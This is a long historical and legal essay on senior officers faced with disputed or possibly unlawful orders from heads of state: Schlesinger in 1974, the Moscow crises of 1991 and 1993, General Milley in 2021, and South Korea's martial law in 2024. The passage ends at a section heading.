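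The Daily Beast defends the story by asking who would write down such an order. It also notes that Brown worded his reply carefully when Ford asked him about it, saying that there had been "no alert" and that headquarters had "no recorded messages" from Schlesinger's office. This leaves open the possibility of a conversation, but the lack of recorded messages counts against the account of Graff's soldier, because a written order that reached a unit in Bavaria should have left copies at several headquarters. After almost half a century, the soldier may have been misremembering a real message, perhaps even Brown's of 8 August, but nobody has shown this.

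Schlesinger probably did ask Brown to make sure he heard about unusual orders, since both Schlesinger and one of the chiefs described something like this. He also seems unlikely to have invented the story, because it did him lasting harm with Ford. The evidence for a written order, a specific rule about nuclear weapons or a role for Kissinger is much weaker, although later accounts repeat these details as fact.

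### Proper channel or interposition?

The best defense of Schlesinger is that he was enforcing the chain of command. In 1974, twelve years before the Goldwater-Nichols Act, orders normally ran from the president to the defense secretary and then through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders. An order that skipped the secretary was irregular, and one that an aide gave in Nixon's name might not have come from the president. Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, had been a four-star general and knew many of the commanders, so it was reasonable for Schlesinger to ask them to check before they moved troops on the word of an aide like him. In 1991, Schlesinger said his purpose had been to protect "the integrity of the chain of command".

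The opposing view is that an instruction not to act on a president's direct orders was interposition, however good the motive, because a defense secretary is the president's agent and gets his authority over the forces from the president. If Nixon had personally telephoned a commander, the call would have been irregular, but the order would still have come from the commander in chief. Schlesinger had no statute like the Command of the Army Act of 1867 to make such an order void. The chain of command rested largely on the executive branch's own directives, which a president could change, and Nixon had told Richardson that seeing the chairman privately was his prerogative.

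The right reading depends on what Schlesinger told Brown. As secretary, Schlesinger had the authority to ask to be informed and to require officers to confirm an aide's instructions with the president, but not to tell them to hold a confirmed presidential order until he approved it. The case against him is strongest for nuclear orders, because the procedure deliberately gave the secretary no veto. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, and even a short search for Schlesinger might have used up the president's time to respond. Requiring Kissinger's signature would have been interposition in any version, since a secretary of state has no place in the military chain of command.

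Schlesinger had lawful alternatives, though none fitted the danger well. Richardson, who had moved to the Justice Department, openly refused Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor and resigned in October 1973. Schlesinger, however, feared an order that might never come, and resigning in advance would have removed the person best placed to stop it. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet could have declared Nixon unable to serve, but that required persuading Ford and many of Nixon's own appointees. Schlesinger could at least have told Ford about his instruction, so that the new president could confirm or cancel it, but by his own account he never discussed it with Ford.

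No court or congressional inquiry ruled on Schlesinger's conduct. Ford called it "inexcusable" and wrote that suggesting commanders might take part in illegal action was "to stab our armed forces in the back". He kept Schlesinger for continuity, then dismissed him in November 1975 after they quarreled over other matters. The official history credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders in his last days, but there is no evidence that Nixon tried to give one. Brown never had to choose between the president and the secretary, though a later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Milley, faced questions about nuclear orders in January 2021.

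## Moscow, 1991 and 1993: rival claimants to supreme command

In Moscow in August 1991, and again in the autumn of 1993, generals received orders from rival claimants to the highest office in the state. Several of the same officers had to choose between them both times. In August 1974, by contrast, everyone agreed that Richard Nixon was still president.

The first crisis began just before the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was due to sign a treaty giving much of his government's power to the Soviet republics. Several senior officials wanted to stop the treaty, including the head of the KGB security service, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defense minister, Marshal Dmitri Yazov. On 18 August 1991 they isolated Gorbachev in his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea. The next morning they announced that he was ill, that Vice-President Gennady Yanaev was acting president and that an Emergency Committee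 had taken charge. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest republic, resisted them from the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. According to an Associated Press report republished by WTOP (2021), he ordered Soviet soldiers on Russian territory to follow his command.

### The nuclear set at Foros

A Soviet president authorized the use of nuclear weapons through the Cheget, a communications set built into a briefcase. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist in nuclear targeting, told US senators in September 1991 that all three men had to approve any use of nuclear weapons except retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). The chiefs of the rocket forces, navy and air force then had to approve it.

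*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) includes translated testimony to prosecutors from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. At 4:32 pm on 18 August, their equipment lost its lines to Moscow. At Gorbachev's house, General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the head of the watch, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that the lines would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose division ran the president's briefcase, heard that a rockslide had cut the cable, but by then he had also heard the news on the radio and drew his own conclusion.

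On the morning of 19 August, Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring Gorbachev's set and its crew back to Moscow. The crew left Gorbachev's house by two in the afternoon and flew out that evening in the president's plane, with the set's memory erased. These officers were supposed to carry out only the president's orders, but they gave up his set because the instruction came from the headquarters they always dealt with.

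### What losing one set changed

Boldyrev told the prosecutors that disconnecting the president's set disabled the whole command system. But a 1992 article in Time said that the system needed only two sets working together, and that the one usually held at the Defense Ministry could replace either of the others. If that was already true in 1991, Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, could have operated the system with the two sets left in Moscow. Tsypkin reports that operators there deactivated both after Gorbachev's set disappeared. He also found no evidence that Yanaev received a set, although under the Soviet rules of succession the military would have activated one for a vice-president who lawfully took over.

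The sets carried permission, which was only one part of a launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander first issued a preliminary command, which connected the links of the system. He could give the launch order only after the early-warning network had signalled a missile attack. For a first strike there would be no such signal, so the General Staff's command post would have to generate one by hand, on the joint orders of the supreme commander and the defense minister. The General Staff then sent out the order with the codes that unlocked the weapons.

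The General Staff held those codes, so Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and a former missile officer, concluded in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that for three days Yazov and Moiseev had the power to launch. According to The Moscow Times, Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup, also concluded that the top generals and the KGB had controlled the weapons all along.

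Boldyrev was probably describing the authorised procedure and Blair the physical ability to get around it. If so, the loss of the president's set prevented an authorised nuclear order, but the people who held the codes could still have bypassed the procedure. The Soviet designers had guarded against a reckless leader much better than the Americans had, but they did it by relying on generals. In Moscow on 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons and was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021).

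### The commanders' reported pact

Blair told the senators on 24 September 1991, at the hearing where Pavlov also spoke, that during the coup the heads of the three services with long-range nuclear weapons had "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters". They were Yuri Maksimov of the rocket forces, Vladimir Chernavin of the navy and Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force. The newspaper's report does not give Blair's source, but he was writing a study with Pavlov, who may have told him.

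Tsypkin repeats the claim and attributes it to "well-informed sources". His footnote refers, through an "ibid.", to page 83 of Shaposhnikov's 1995 memoir. Shaposhnikov was one of the three men involved, so this would be first-hand testimony, but "well-informed sources" would be a strange way to describe him. The page number would also fit Blair's 1993 book, which Tsypkin cites for the pages that follow. If Tsypkin meant to cite Blair, his article does not add a second witness's account.

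Separate evidence about Maksimov comes from a Chicago Tribune report of 28 August 1991, which the blog Vukutu reproduces. It quotes Blair as saying that US intelligence had overheard Maksimov ordering his mobile SS-25 missiles back to their bases. Yazov had just put the armed forces on increased readiness, so this was the opposite of what the plotters wanted. The navy and air force look less defiant. General Konstantin Kobets, who led an official review of the high command's conduct, said that the readiness order had reached missile submarines in the Arctic and that aircraft had received their weapons, as the plans required. The navy and air force chiefs may still have agreed to refuse a launch, but they did not stop the preparations.

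Kobets was speaking at a Russian parliamentary hearing in February 1992, translated in *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup (1996)*. Shaposhnikov also testified there, before deputies who would have admired anyone who had kept nuclear weapons from the plotters, but the published transcript, which is abridged, does not mention a pact. In a newspaper interview days after the coup, he had described a different agreement with Pavel Grachev, the commander of the paratroops, to refuse any order that might do irreparable harm.

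Some understanding among the three is plausible, since on 21 August all of them urged Yazov to withdraw the troops from Moscow. But the evidence for a specific nuclear pact comes mostly from Blair, and nobody has shown that the plotters considered giving a nuclear order.

If the commanders did agree to refuse, they had a stronger justification than James Schlesinger had in 1974, because by Pavlov's account their approval, unlike Schlesinger's, was already part of the procedure. Blair still found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle had been the opinions of individual service chiefs.

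### Troops who would deploy but not attack

In *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, Brusstar and Jones (1995) distinguish between deploying troops and employing them. In August 1991 the army deployed almost without objection. Shaposhnikov told the hearing that about 5,000 soldiers and more than 350 tanks had reinforced the Moscow garrison. But in Leningrad, the district commander worked with the mayor and kept troops out of the city.

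Using the troops against Yeltsin was much harder. On the evening of 19 August, a deputy defense minister, Vladislav Achalov, ordered Grachev to arrest Yeltsin. The Moscow Times (2011) reported Grachev's later claim that he and his deputies refused, and that the commander of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, agreed to refuse too. In September 1991, Grachev gave investigators a less heroic account, saying that at a meeting on 20 August to plan an attack on the White House, he had thought the idea dubious but "kept my opinion to myself". He also admitted that he had helped plan the state of emergency before the coup.

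Yazov called off the attack that night after Achalov reported on the size of the crowds around the building. Three civilians had died in a clash with an armoured vehicle. Very few soldiers had changed sides, though one major brought six tanks to defend the parliament. Most senior officers obeyed until the next order would have meant killing large numbers of people. Their evident reluctance was one reason Yazov never gave that order.

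### New rules for orders

Shaposhnikov replaced Yazov as defense minister and had to decide which officers had done wrong. He removed commanders who had organized meetings in support of the Emergency Committee or punished subordinates who opposed it, but he did not punish anyone merely for carrying out the order to raise readiness. By Kobets's count, 31 members of the high command lost their posts and the forces discharged 316 generals and other officers.

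Kobets complained that no law had named the president as supreme commander in peacetime, although Gorbachev held the title. Standing instructions from the Communist Party and the government had told commanders what to do in an emergency, and refusing to follow them could have meant a court-martial. Asked whether soldiers should disobey criminal orders, Kobets and Shaposhnikov both opposed leaving that judgment to each soldier. Shaposhnikov proposed making the commander who gave an order answer for its legality.

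Holding someone responsible for an order requires proof of who gave it. Shaposhnikov said that regiments had often moved on spoken instructions, and that he had stopped this. Any movement now needed the approval of both the president and the Supreme Soviet, the standing parliament, and a document signed by the commander in chief and the chief of the General Staff. Written records had already proved useful. After the coup failed, a lieutenant at headquarters was told to burn its coded messages but kept them, and Gorbachev thanked him, according to a Moscow radio broadcast translated by JPRS (1991), a US government service.

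The new rule was no help if the president and the Supreme Soviet disagreed. In November 1992, while Yeltsin was fighting his own parliament, Grachev, by then Russia's defense minister, said he was loyal to "the President, the Supreme Soviet, and the people", the U.S. Naval Institute (1993) reported. Conscripts were still swearing allegiance to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, because several commanders had opposed a new oath.

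### Two presidents and two defense ministers

On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin issued Decree 1400, which dissolved parliament and called elections. The constitution then in force gave him no such power. Under an article added the year before, a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected state body lost those powers immediately. The Constitutional Court ruled nine to four that the decree was unlawful and gave grounds for removing him. Parliament declared that his powers had ended and swore in the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, as acting president. It then appointed Achalov, who had ordered Yeltsin's arrest in 1991, as its own defense minister.

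Yeltsin's better arguments were political. Voters had expressed confidence in him in a referendum in April, and the parliament, elected in Soviet times, kept amending the constitution to reduce his powers. But an officer who followed only the law and the court would have had to treat Rutskoi as commander in chief.

Defence Minister Pavel Grachev had encouraged Yeltsin to act against parliament and approved the plan on 12 September 1993, though five days later he asked for a delay. Once Yeltsin had issued the decree dissolving parliament, Grachev's ministry publicly supported him. Yet according to Brusstar and Jones, the ministry's board of senior generals reportedly voted unanimously for complete neutrality on 22 September, and Grachev went along. In a survey three days later, 80 per cent of the servicemen questioned wanted the army to stay out.

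Most Russian officers, according to PONARS Eurasia, thought it was not their job to decide who ruled, so staying out suited them. But staying out favored Yeltsin, who kept control of the ministries. On 28 September the Interior Ministry sealed off the parliament building. Achalov had a title but no headquarters, and a regimental commander who obeyed him would have had to defy every superior between the regiment and the General Staff. Grachev counted about two dozen officers who joined the defenders individually. Two small groups also set out for Moscow, from Podolsk and Noginsk, but the authorities detained both on the way.

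### The night of 3 October

On Sunday 3 October demonstrators broke through the police lines around the White House and seized the mayor's office. In the evening supporters of parliament attacked the Ostankino television centre. Yeltsin telephoned Grachev repeatedly and got "elusive" answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eruption of Violence Points Up Disarray at the Kremlin*. A Russian military analyst cited in the article reported that the General Staff polled regional commanders by telephone before it declared its support for Yeltsin at about ten o'clock.

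Even then the generals did not move quickly. In the early hours of 4 October, Yeltsin went to the Defense Ministry with his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. Chernomyrdin asked for suggestions and, by Yeltsin's account, got only "a heavy, morose silence". An officer of the presidential guard then proposed an assault with ten tanks. The Los Angeles Times (1994), citing Yeltsin's memoir, reported that Grachev asked whether Yeltsin was specifically ordering him to use tanks in Moscow, and that Chernomyrdin rebuked him. At about five in the morning Yeltsin met officers of Alpha and Vympel, two special units with key parts in the assault, and almost all of them lowered their eyes.

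In a later interview, *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*, Grachev recalled telling Yeltsin, "Give me a written order, and I am ready to execute it." By his account, Yeltsin angrily promised one, but it never came, and Yeltsin telephoned at about five to hint that a spoken order would have to do. Yeltsin's memoir contradicts this, describing a written directive that he had an aide prepare. In both accounts Grachev agreed to attack, but in his own he did so without a written order.

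He put a captain in the gunner's seat of a tank and a senior lieutenant in the driver's, and told them which window to hit. He insisted that the tank fired only six inert rounds, though he also remembered the building catching fire. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that troops stormed the lower floors in the morning and that Rutskoi and the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, surrendered after six in the evening.

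*1993 Russian Constitutional Crisis* (Gillham, 2026) gives a death toll of 147, close to the official figure of 150. Grachev said he had lost nine men. When his interviewer mentioned estimates of 200 to 400 dead among the defenders, he said only that there had been many. The captain became a Hero of Russia, but the army transferred both officers to other units and kept their names secret.

### What a signature could protect against

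Grachev had good reason to want a signature. In April 1989 soldiers broke up a rally in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia, leaving twenty people dead, and the public blamed the general in command. Officers learned to be wary of doubtful orders to act at home, and an account republished by Weapons and Warfare connects Grachev's demand with that lesson.

In 1993 a written order from Yeltsin would have protected Grachev only if Yeltsin won, because it would have stopped Yeltsin from blaming his generals afterwards. If Rutskoi had won, the order would have proved that Grachev knowingly served a president whose powers had lapsed. Ulysses Grant did not face this risk when he asked Andrew Johnson for a written order in 1868, because nobody disputed that Johnson was president. Grachev's demand for a written order did force Yeltsin to take responsibility in front of witnesses, and it gave Grachev a few hours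 to see how the fighting went.

### Why the army chose Yeltsin

Fear of backing the loser explains much of the waiting. Each commander was safest on the side that most other commanders chose, which is presumably why the General Staff telephoned the regions before taking a side. Grachev's record in 1991 also fits this explanation. But a simple wish to join the winner doesn't explain the timing, since the General Staff backed Yeltsin on an evening when he seemed close to losing control of Moscow.

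The violence at Ostankino probably explains why the army attacked the White House in 1993 but not in 1991. Brusstar and Jones conclude that the army used force only when key members of the high command saw an immediate threat to the stability of the state. In 1991 the generals held back because an attack would itself have risked civil war. By the night of 3 October 1993, they could see doing nothing as the greater risk. The street fighting also let them treat obeying Yeltsin as a matter of restoring public order, without deciding whether he was still president.

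The ministry's existing chain of command then determined which side the troops obeyed. Grachev had appointed friends to command the services, and his instructions reached the divisions in the usual way. Officers' private opinions mattered less. In a later survey, 51 per cent of officers said they would have disobeyed an order to storm the White House.

Yeltsin suspended the Constitutional Court within days of the assault. In December voters approved a new constitution, which his side had drafted, giving the president command of the armed forces and the power to dissolve the lower house in certain circumstances. The new constitution could not make Decree 1400 lawful under the one in force in September 1993, but later officers and officials would work under the new one.

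No court tried Grachev for the assault. In February 1994 the new lower house amnestied the 1991 plotters and the leaders of the 1993 resistance. Varennikov, who had told Kirillov at Foros that the lines would stay off, refused the amnesty and demanded a trial. The military bench of Russia's Supreme Court acquitted him that August, finding that he had followed Yazov's orders.

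## Washington, January 2021: General Milley, the Speaker and the nuclear procedures

In January 2021, unlike in Moscow in 1993, nobody in the chain of command disputed who was president. But some senior officials and legislators feared what Donald Trump might do with the armed forces before his term ended. Trump had refused to accept his defeat in the November election, and on 6 January his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Two days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, took a call from the Speaker of the House about nuclear weapons, and met staff officers to review the launch procedures.

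*Peril* (September 2021), by the reporters Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, made these events widely known. Milley gave his own account under oath that month, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). The accounts largely agree about who spoke to whom but differ on what Milley told the staff officers to do.

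### Two calls to General Li

Milley spoke to General Li Zuocheng of the People's Liberation Army on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. He testified that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to make the October call. Eight people sat in on it, and Milley reported on it within half an hour. The Chinese asked for the second call on 31 December, and a civilian Pentagon official helped arrange it. Eleven people sat in on that call, and Milley then told the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about it. He also briefed Christopher Miller, who had become acting defense secretary after Trump dismissed Esper.

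On this account, the calls were part of Milley's job. He gave no order to any American unit during them, and he was following Defense Department guidance to talk to the Chinese. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) also lists earlier conversations with Li in December 2019 and April 2020. The details come from Milley, but so many people listened to the calls or received reports of them that a false account would have been easy to expose.

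DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* reports a more serious claim by Woodward and Costa, that Milley had promised to warn China first if Trump ordered an attack. A chairman has no authority to promise a foreign general advance notice of an attack. Milley did not address the alleged promise in his opening statement. He said his message to Li had been "We are not going to attack you", and that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack.

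### The Speaker's question

Later on 8 January the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, telephoned Milley to ask about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley testified that he told her only the president could authorise a launch, but that he did not carry it out alone. He also told her that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, and that there was "no chance of an illegal, unauthorized, or accidental launch".

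Woodward and Costa quote what they describe as a transcript, in which Milley promises more. *The Good Officer*, by the law professor John Dehn (2022), cites passages in which Milley told Pelosi that the procedures would stop a president from ordering a launch "illegally, immorally, unethically", and that he would "prevent" unwarranted uses of the military at home or abroad.

Pelosi could not give Milley an order. She led one chamber of Congress, which can bind the armed forces only by passing laws and had passed none against a president using nuclear weapons first. The House impeached Trump on 13 January, but removing him required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Milley therefore faced pressure from a second principal, in the terms of agency theory, but not two conflicting commands. He could properly explain the procedures to her, and he testified that he told Miller about the call immediately.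 But if he promised her that he would prevent "unwarranted" uses of force, he was offering to block a president's orders, which neither of them had the authority to do.

Even in his testimony, Milley overstated the protection against an illegal launch. The launch procedure guards against an unauthorised launch, but it would prevent an illegal one only if someone who received the order recognised that it was illegal and refused to carry it out.

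### What Milley told the staff officers

Milley acknowledged to the senators that the chairman is an adviser outside the chain of command. He said he was part of a "chain of communication", which presidential directive and Defense Department instruction had established so that the president would be fully informed before using nuclear weapons.

Milley testified that after Pelosi's call he held a short meeting with key members of his staff "to refresh all of us on the procedures", which more junior officers practised daily. He denied trying to change the process or to insert himself in the chain of command.

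In 2022, Senator Charles Grassley and Jim Banks, then a member of the House, summarised the book's version in questions to the Pentagon's inspector general. Grassley's office (2025) released the questions again with a new letter. In the book's version, Milley summoned senior operations officers from the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon post that would transmit a launch order, and made each of them promise to check with him before acting on the president's orders. According to Dehn, in the book, Milley asks to be involved in "any order for military action", including conventional operations.

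The command center belongs to the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, so both accounts may describe the same officers. Milley had the authority to tell them to telephone him if the president called. He was already expected to advise the president under the procedures, so reminding the officers of this did not change the procedures.

A promise to check with Milley before acting would have been different from an instruction to inform him. Suppose Trump had called the center, proved his identity, ordered a strike and told the duty officer to leave Milley out. An officer instructed only to inform the chairman could have sent the launch message while a colleague telephoned Milley, but one who had promised to check first would have had to hold a valid order until somebody found him. A presidential directive gave the chairman a place in the conversation, and Milley had no authority to turn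 it into a condition on the president's orders.

It is not clear which of these he asked for. Grassley and Banks noted that Woodward and Costa had recorded nearly all their interviews, but no recording of the meeting is public. When the two legislators asked Milley whether the books portrayed him accurately, he said he had not read them.

Milley's civilian superiors knew about the calls to Li, and Miller knew about Pelosi's call. In his opening statement, Milley did not claim to have told Miller what he had said to the staff officers. Grassley and Banks asked whether Miller or his deputy had approved it, and they cited the book's claim that Milley had kept his plan within the "tightest possible circle". Milley hardly needed approval to remind officers of existing procedures, but if he had put a condition on the president's orders, he should at least have told the acting secretary.

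Woodward and Costa write that Milley thought of this as having to "pull a Schlesinger", a reference to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's reported instruction in 1974. Grassley and Banks objected that Schlesinger was the senior civilian in the chain of command below the president, while Milley was a general outside it. This is their best argument, because Schlesinger could say that he was protecting his own place in the chain and Milley could not.

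### Would an officer refuse?

Two heads of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, had publicly discussed illegal launch orders in November 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the command until 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the duty to refuse illegal orders covered nuclear ones, and that a nuclear order had to meet the usual requirements of the law of war, including military necessity and proportionality. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander said he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know.

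Four days later General John Hyten, who then held the post, said at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and the two to then work out other options. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* cites Hyten when it describes a constitutional "compact" in which soldiers obey and the chain of command, including its civilians, takes care that its orders are lawful.

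Hyten's answer assumes that the president consults him, which the procedure does not require, and has time to listen. With missiles approaching, the two might have only a few minutes to talk.

An officer would also find it hard to judge whether the order itself was lawful. Military lawyers review the standing strike plans in advance, so an order to carry out one of them would probably look lawful. But its legality could depend on the circumstances, since a strike on missile silos might be legal if an enemy was about to fire the missiles and illegal if no attack was likely. The duty officer would know whether the warning systems had detected a launch, but not necessarily what intelligence had persuaded the president to strike first. Dehn argues that people carrying out orders from a much higher headquarters seldom know enough to assess their legality.

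The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also takes a broad view of the president's powers. According to Dehn, it holds that presidents may use force abroad without Congress's approval if they consider it in the national interest and do not expect a major war. An unprovoked nuclear attack on China could hardly meet the second condition. But after the ruling against Michael New in 2001, an officer who refused solely because Congress had not approved the attack could have expected little support from the military courts.

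The generals' assurances are therefore most credible for an order that nobody could defend, such as destroying a city in a country at peace with the United States, and much less credible for a first strike that the president describes as preventing an attack.

### Dehn's defence from necessity

Dehn thinks that even an officer who interferes with the president's command may sometimes be justified. He starts from an 1810 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that saving the country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws. Jefferson allowed this only to people with great responsibilities. Such an officer acts "at his own peril" and must "throw himself on the justice of his country".

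Criminal law has a similar defence, called necessity, for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. A lost hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard could raise it, for example. The danger must be clear and imminent, the act must be likely to avert it, there must be no effective legal alternative, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided.

Dehn adapts this into a two-part test. First, the official must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that carrying out the president's order or plan would be unlawful or would seriously damage constitutional principles of the highest order. Second, the official may take only the measures he or she reasonably believes necessary to prevent it. In *The Good Officer*, a longer article with the same main title, Dehn (2024) calls this the "necessity of constitutional fidelity" and considers when resistance inside the executive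 branch should become open disobedience.

The test would cover very few people, since only the most senior officials normally know enough to apply it. It would almost never permit a coup, because a coup would do more constitutional damage than it prevented. In Milley's case, Dehn points out that Trump had put loyalists in senior defence and intelligence posts and that advisers were suggesting he use the military to overturn the election. Congress could not have stopped a launch in time. Dehn concludes that Milley may reasonably have thought it would help if officers consulted him before carrying out an order.

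Alexander Vindman, the Army officer who had reported Trump's pressure on Ukraine in 2019, argued that Milley should have resigned instead. Dehn replied that a resignation might have made it easier for Trump to misuse the military. Tom Nichols, then a professor at the Naval War College, thought Milley had overstepped his authority but that Americans should be glad he had.

Milley's testimony is a bigger problem for the defence. Dehn's first condition requires near certainty about an unlawful order or plan, but Milley swore he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China. Grassley and Banks asked why he would take precautions against an attack he was sure would not happen. A president with no plan to attack might form one later, and Woodward and Costa write that Milley feared Trump could "go rogue". But fear of what a president might do falls well short of near certainty, and any general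 who distrusted a president could claim the same fear. Dehn concedes that outsiders lack the information to judge whether Milley's beliefs were reasonable.

The necessity defence also conflicts with Milley's account of the meeting. He would need the defence only if he had added a step to the procedures rather than just reviewed them, and he denied under oath that he had added one.

Dehn would probably allow measures to stop a president from starting "an unnecessary war". That is too broad, because elected civilians have the right to be wrong about whether a war is necessary. His test would be safer if it covered only unlawful orders. The Claremont Institute's *Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite* argues the opposite, that officers fulfil their oath to the Constitution by obeying the officers above them and ultimately the president. Read strictly, that would not let officers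 refuse manifestly unlawful orders, although US military law requires them to.

Secrecy counts against Milley under both Jefferson's standard and Braver's rule of open refusal. If Milley did make the staff officers promise to check with him, he could have told Miller that day and accepted the consequences. Maurer wants Congress to enact a limited "safe harbor" for senior officers who defy certain orders to use force at home. His proposal would give officers some guidance before a crisis, but it does not cover nuclear orders.

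Charles Ray, a former ambassador and Army veteran, does not think Milley's actions damaged civilian control. In his essay, paired with an opposing one by Marcum in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, he worries more about how little restrains the president and concludes that only voters can effectively control a rogue one. But voters had already rejected Trump, and Pelosi was worried about the twelve days before he left office.

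### Reviews and penalties

The first official review ended in Milley's favour, though without a public explanation. In May 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, told Grassley and Banks that his office had examined four books, Milley's testimony and many other records, some of them classified. He concluded that further inquiry was not warranted but did not answer their questions about the meeting (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023).

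President Joe Biden pardoned Milley in January 2025, during his last hours in office. The pardon covers any offences since the start of 2014 connected with Milley's service as chief of staff of the Army or chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the text quoted by the newsletter writer John Lucas in *Whither General Milley?*

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew Milley's security clearance and bodyguards without waiting for the results of a new inspector general's inquiry, which he ordered the same day. The inquiry could lead to a reduction in rank, according to *Gen. Milley to lose security detail, clearance and face probe, Pentagon says* (Axios, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that Milley had the bodyguards because of Iranian threats made after a US drone strike killed General Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Hegseth's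 chief of staff justified the inquiry by saying that "undermining the chain of command is corrosive to our national security".

The pardon makes a criminal case over the events of January 2021 very unlikely, but it may not protect Milley's rank. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense secretary pulls Trump critic Gen. Milley's security clearance and protective detail* (2025) described whether it does as unclear. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Pentagon could recall him for a court-martial. Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers?* says "Probably not", while Lucas argues that retired officers can be recalled at any time.

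In December 2025 a retired service member writing as George Agese (2025) complained that the inquiry had lasted more than 300 days without a result. He wanted Hegseth to override the directive that reserves cases against three- and four-star officers for the inspector general, and to order an Army investigation, which normally takes one to three months. That would be quicker, but it would let a secretary who had already punished Milley choose a different investigator.

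A new inspector general, Platte Moring, took office on 22 December 2025. The inspector general has not announced a finding on whether Milley undermined the chain of command. In February 2026, Hegseth reportedly forced out Colonel Dave Butler, who had been Milley's spokesman (Washington Examiner, *Hegseth reportedly pushes out Army chief of public affairs*).

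## Seoul, December 2024: a president's troops and a parliament's vote

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers to the National Assembly while its members were gathering to overrule him. Several generals and colonels had to decide within minutes how far to obey.

Yoon announced martial law on television, blaming the opposition parties that controlled the Assembly. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency, and South Korea was in neither. General Park An-su, the army's chief of staff, became martial law commander, and a decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

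### From declaration to lifting

The times of the helicopter flights and the vote come from Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). The times of the orders to the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul, come from *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), an article in the weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | General Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command tells Colonel Cho Sung-hyun to prepare to assemble troops |
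| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses to let army helicopters cross Seoul, the first of three refusals |
| 23:40 | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00:32 to 00:36 | Yoon telephones Lee three times |
| 00:42 | Lee orders Cho to have lawmakers removed from the building |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| 01:04 | Fifty more of Cho's soldiers reach Seogang Bridge |
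| 01:20 | Cho tells them to wait there |
| About 04:30 | Yoon lifts martial law |

Aircraft needed Colonel Kim's approval to enter the airspace over the capital. He asked what the flights were for and refused three times because nobody gave him a clear answer. Won estimates that his refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Controlling the airspace was Kim's job, so he could turn down a request that gave no clear purpose without having to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

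Without the delay, the first soldiers would have landed at about 23:00, two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes. Nobody can know whether the extra time would have let them stop the vote, because many of the soldiers who did arrive avoided using force. But they would probably have found far fewer lawmakers in the building and a smaller crowd outside.

### What the vote did

Under article 77 of the South Korean constitution, "the President shall comply" when a majority of all members of the Assembly (151 of 300) asks for martial law to end. All 190 members who had reached the chamber voted in favour, some after climbing the Assembly's walls.

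The article puts a duty on the president and does not mention the armed forces. Yoon was still commander in chief after the vote, and neither the Assembly nor its Speaker could order a battalion to leave. Martial law therefore formally remained in force for about three and a half hours, although Yoon was obliged to end it. The troops at the Assembly withdrew soon after the vote, before he ended it, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

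An officer who kept soldiers in place briefly after the 01:02 vote, while the president arranged to comply with it, would probably have been acting lawfully. But an order to stop lawmakers from meeting was unlawful at any hour, because the constitution lets martial law alter the powers of the executive and the courts but not those of the legislature. Officers who received such an order before the vote had no contrary decision of the Assembly to weigh against it, because the order was meant to prevent one.

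### "Drag out the people inside"

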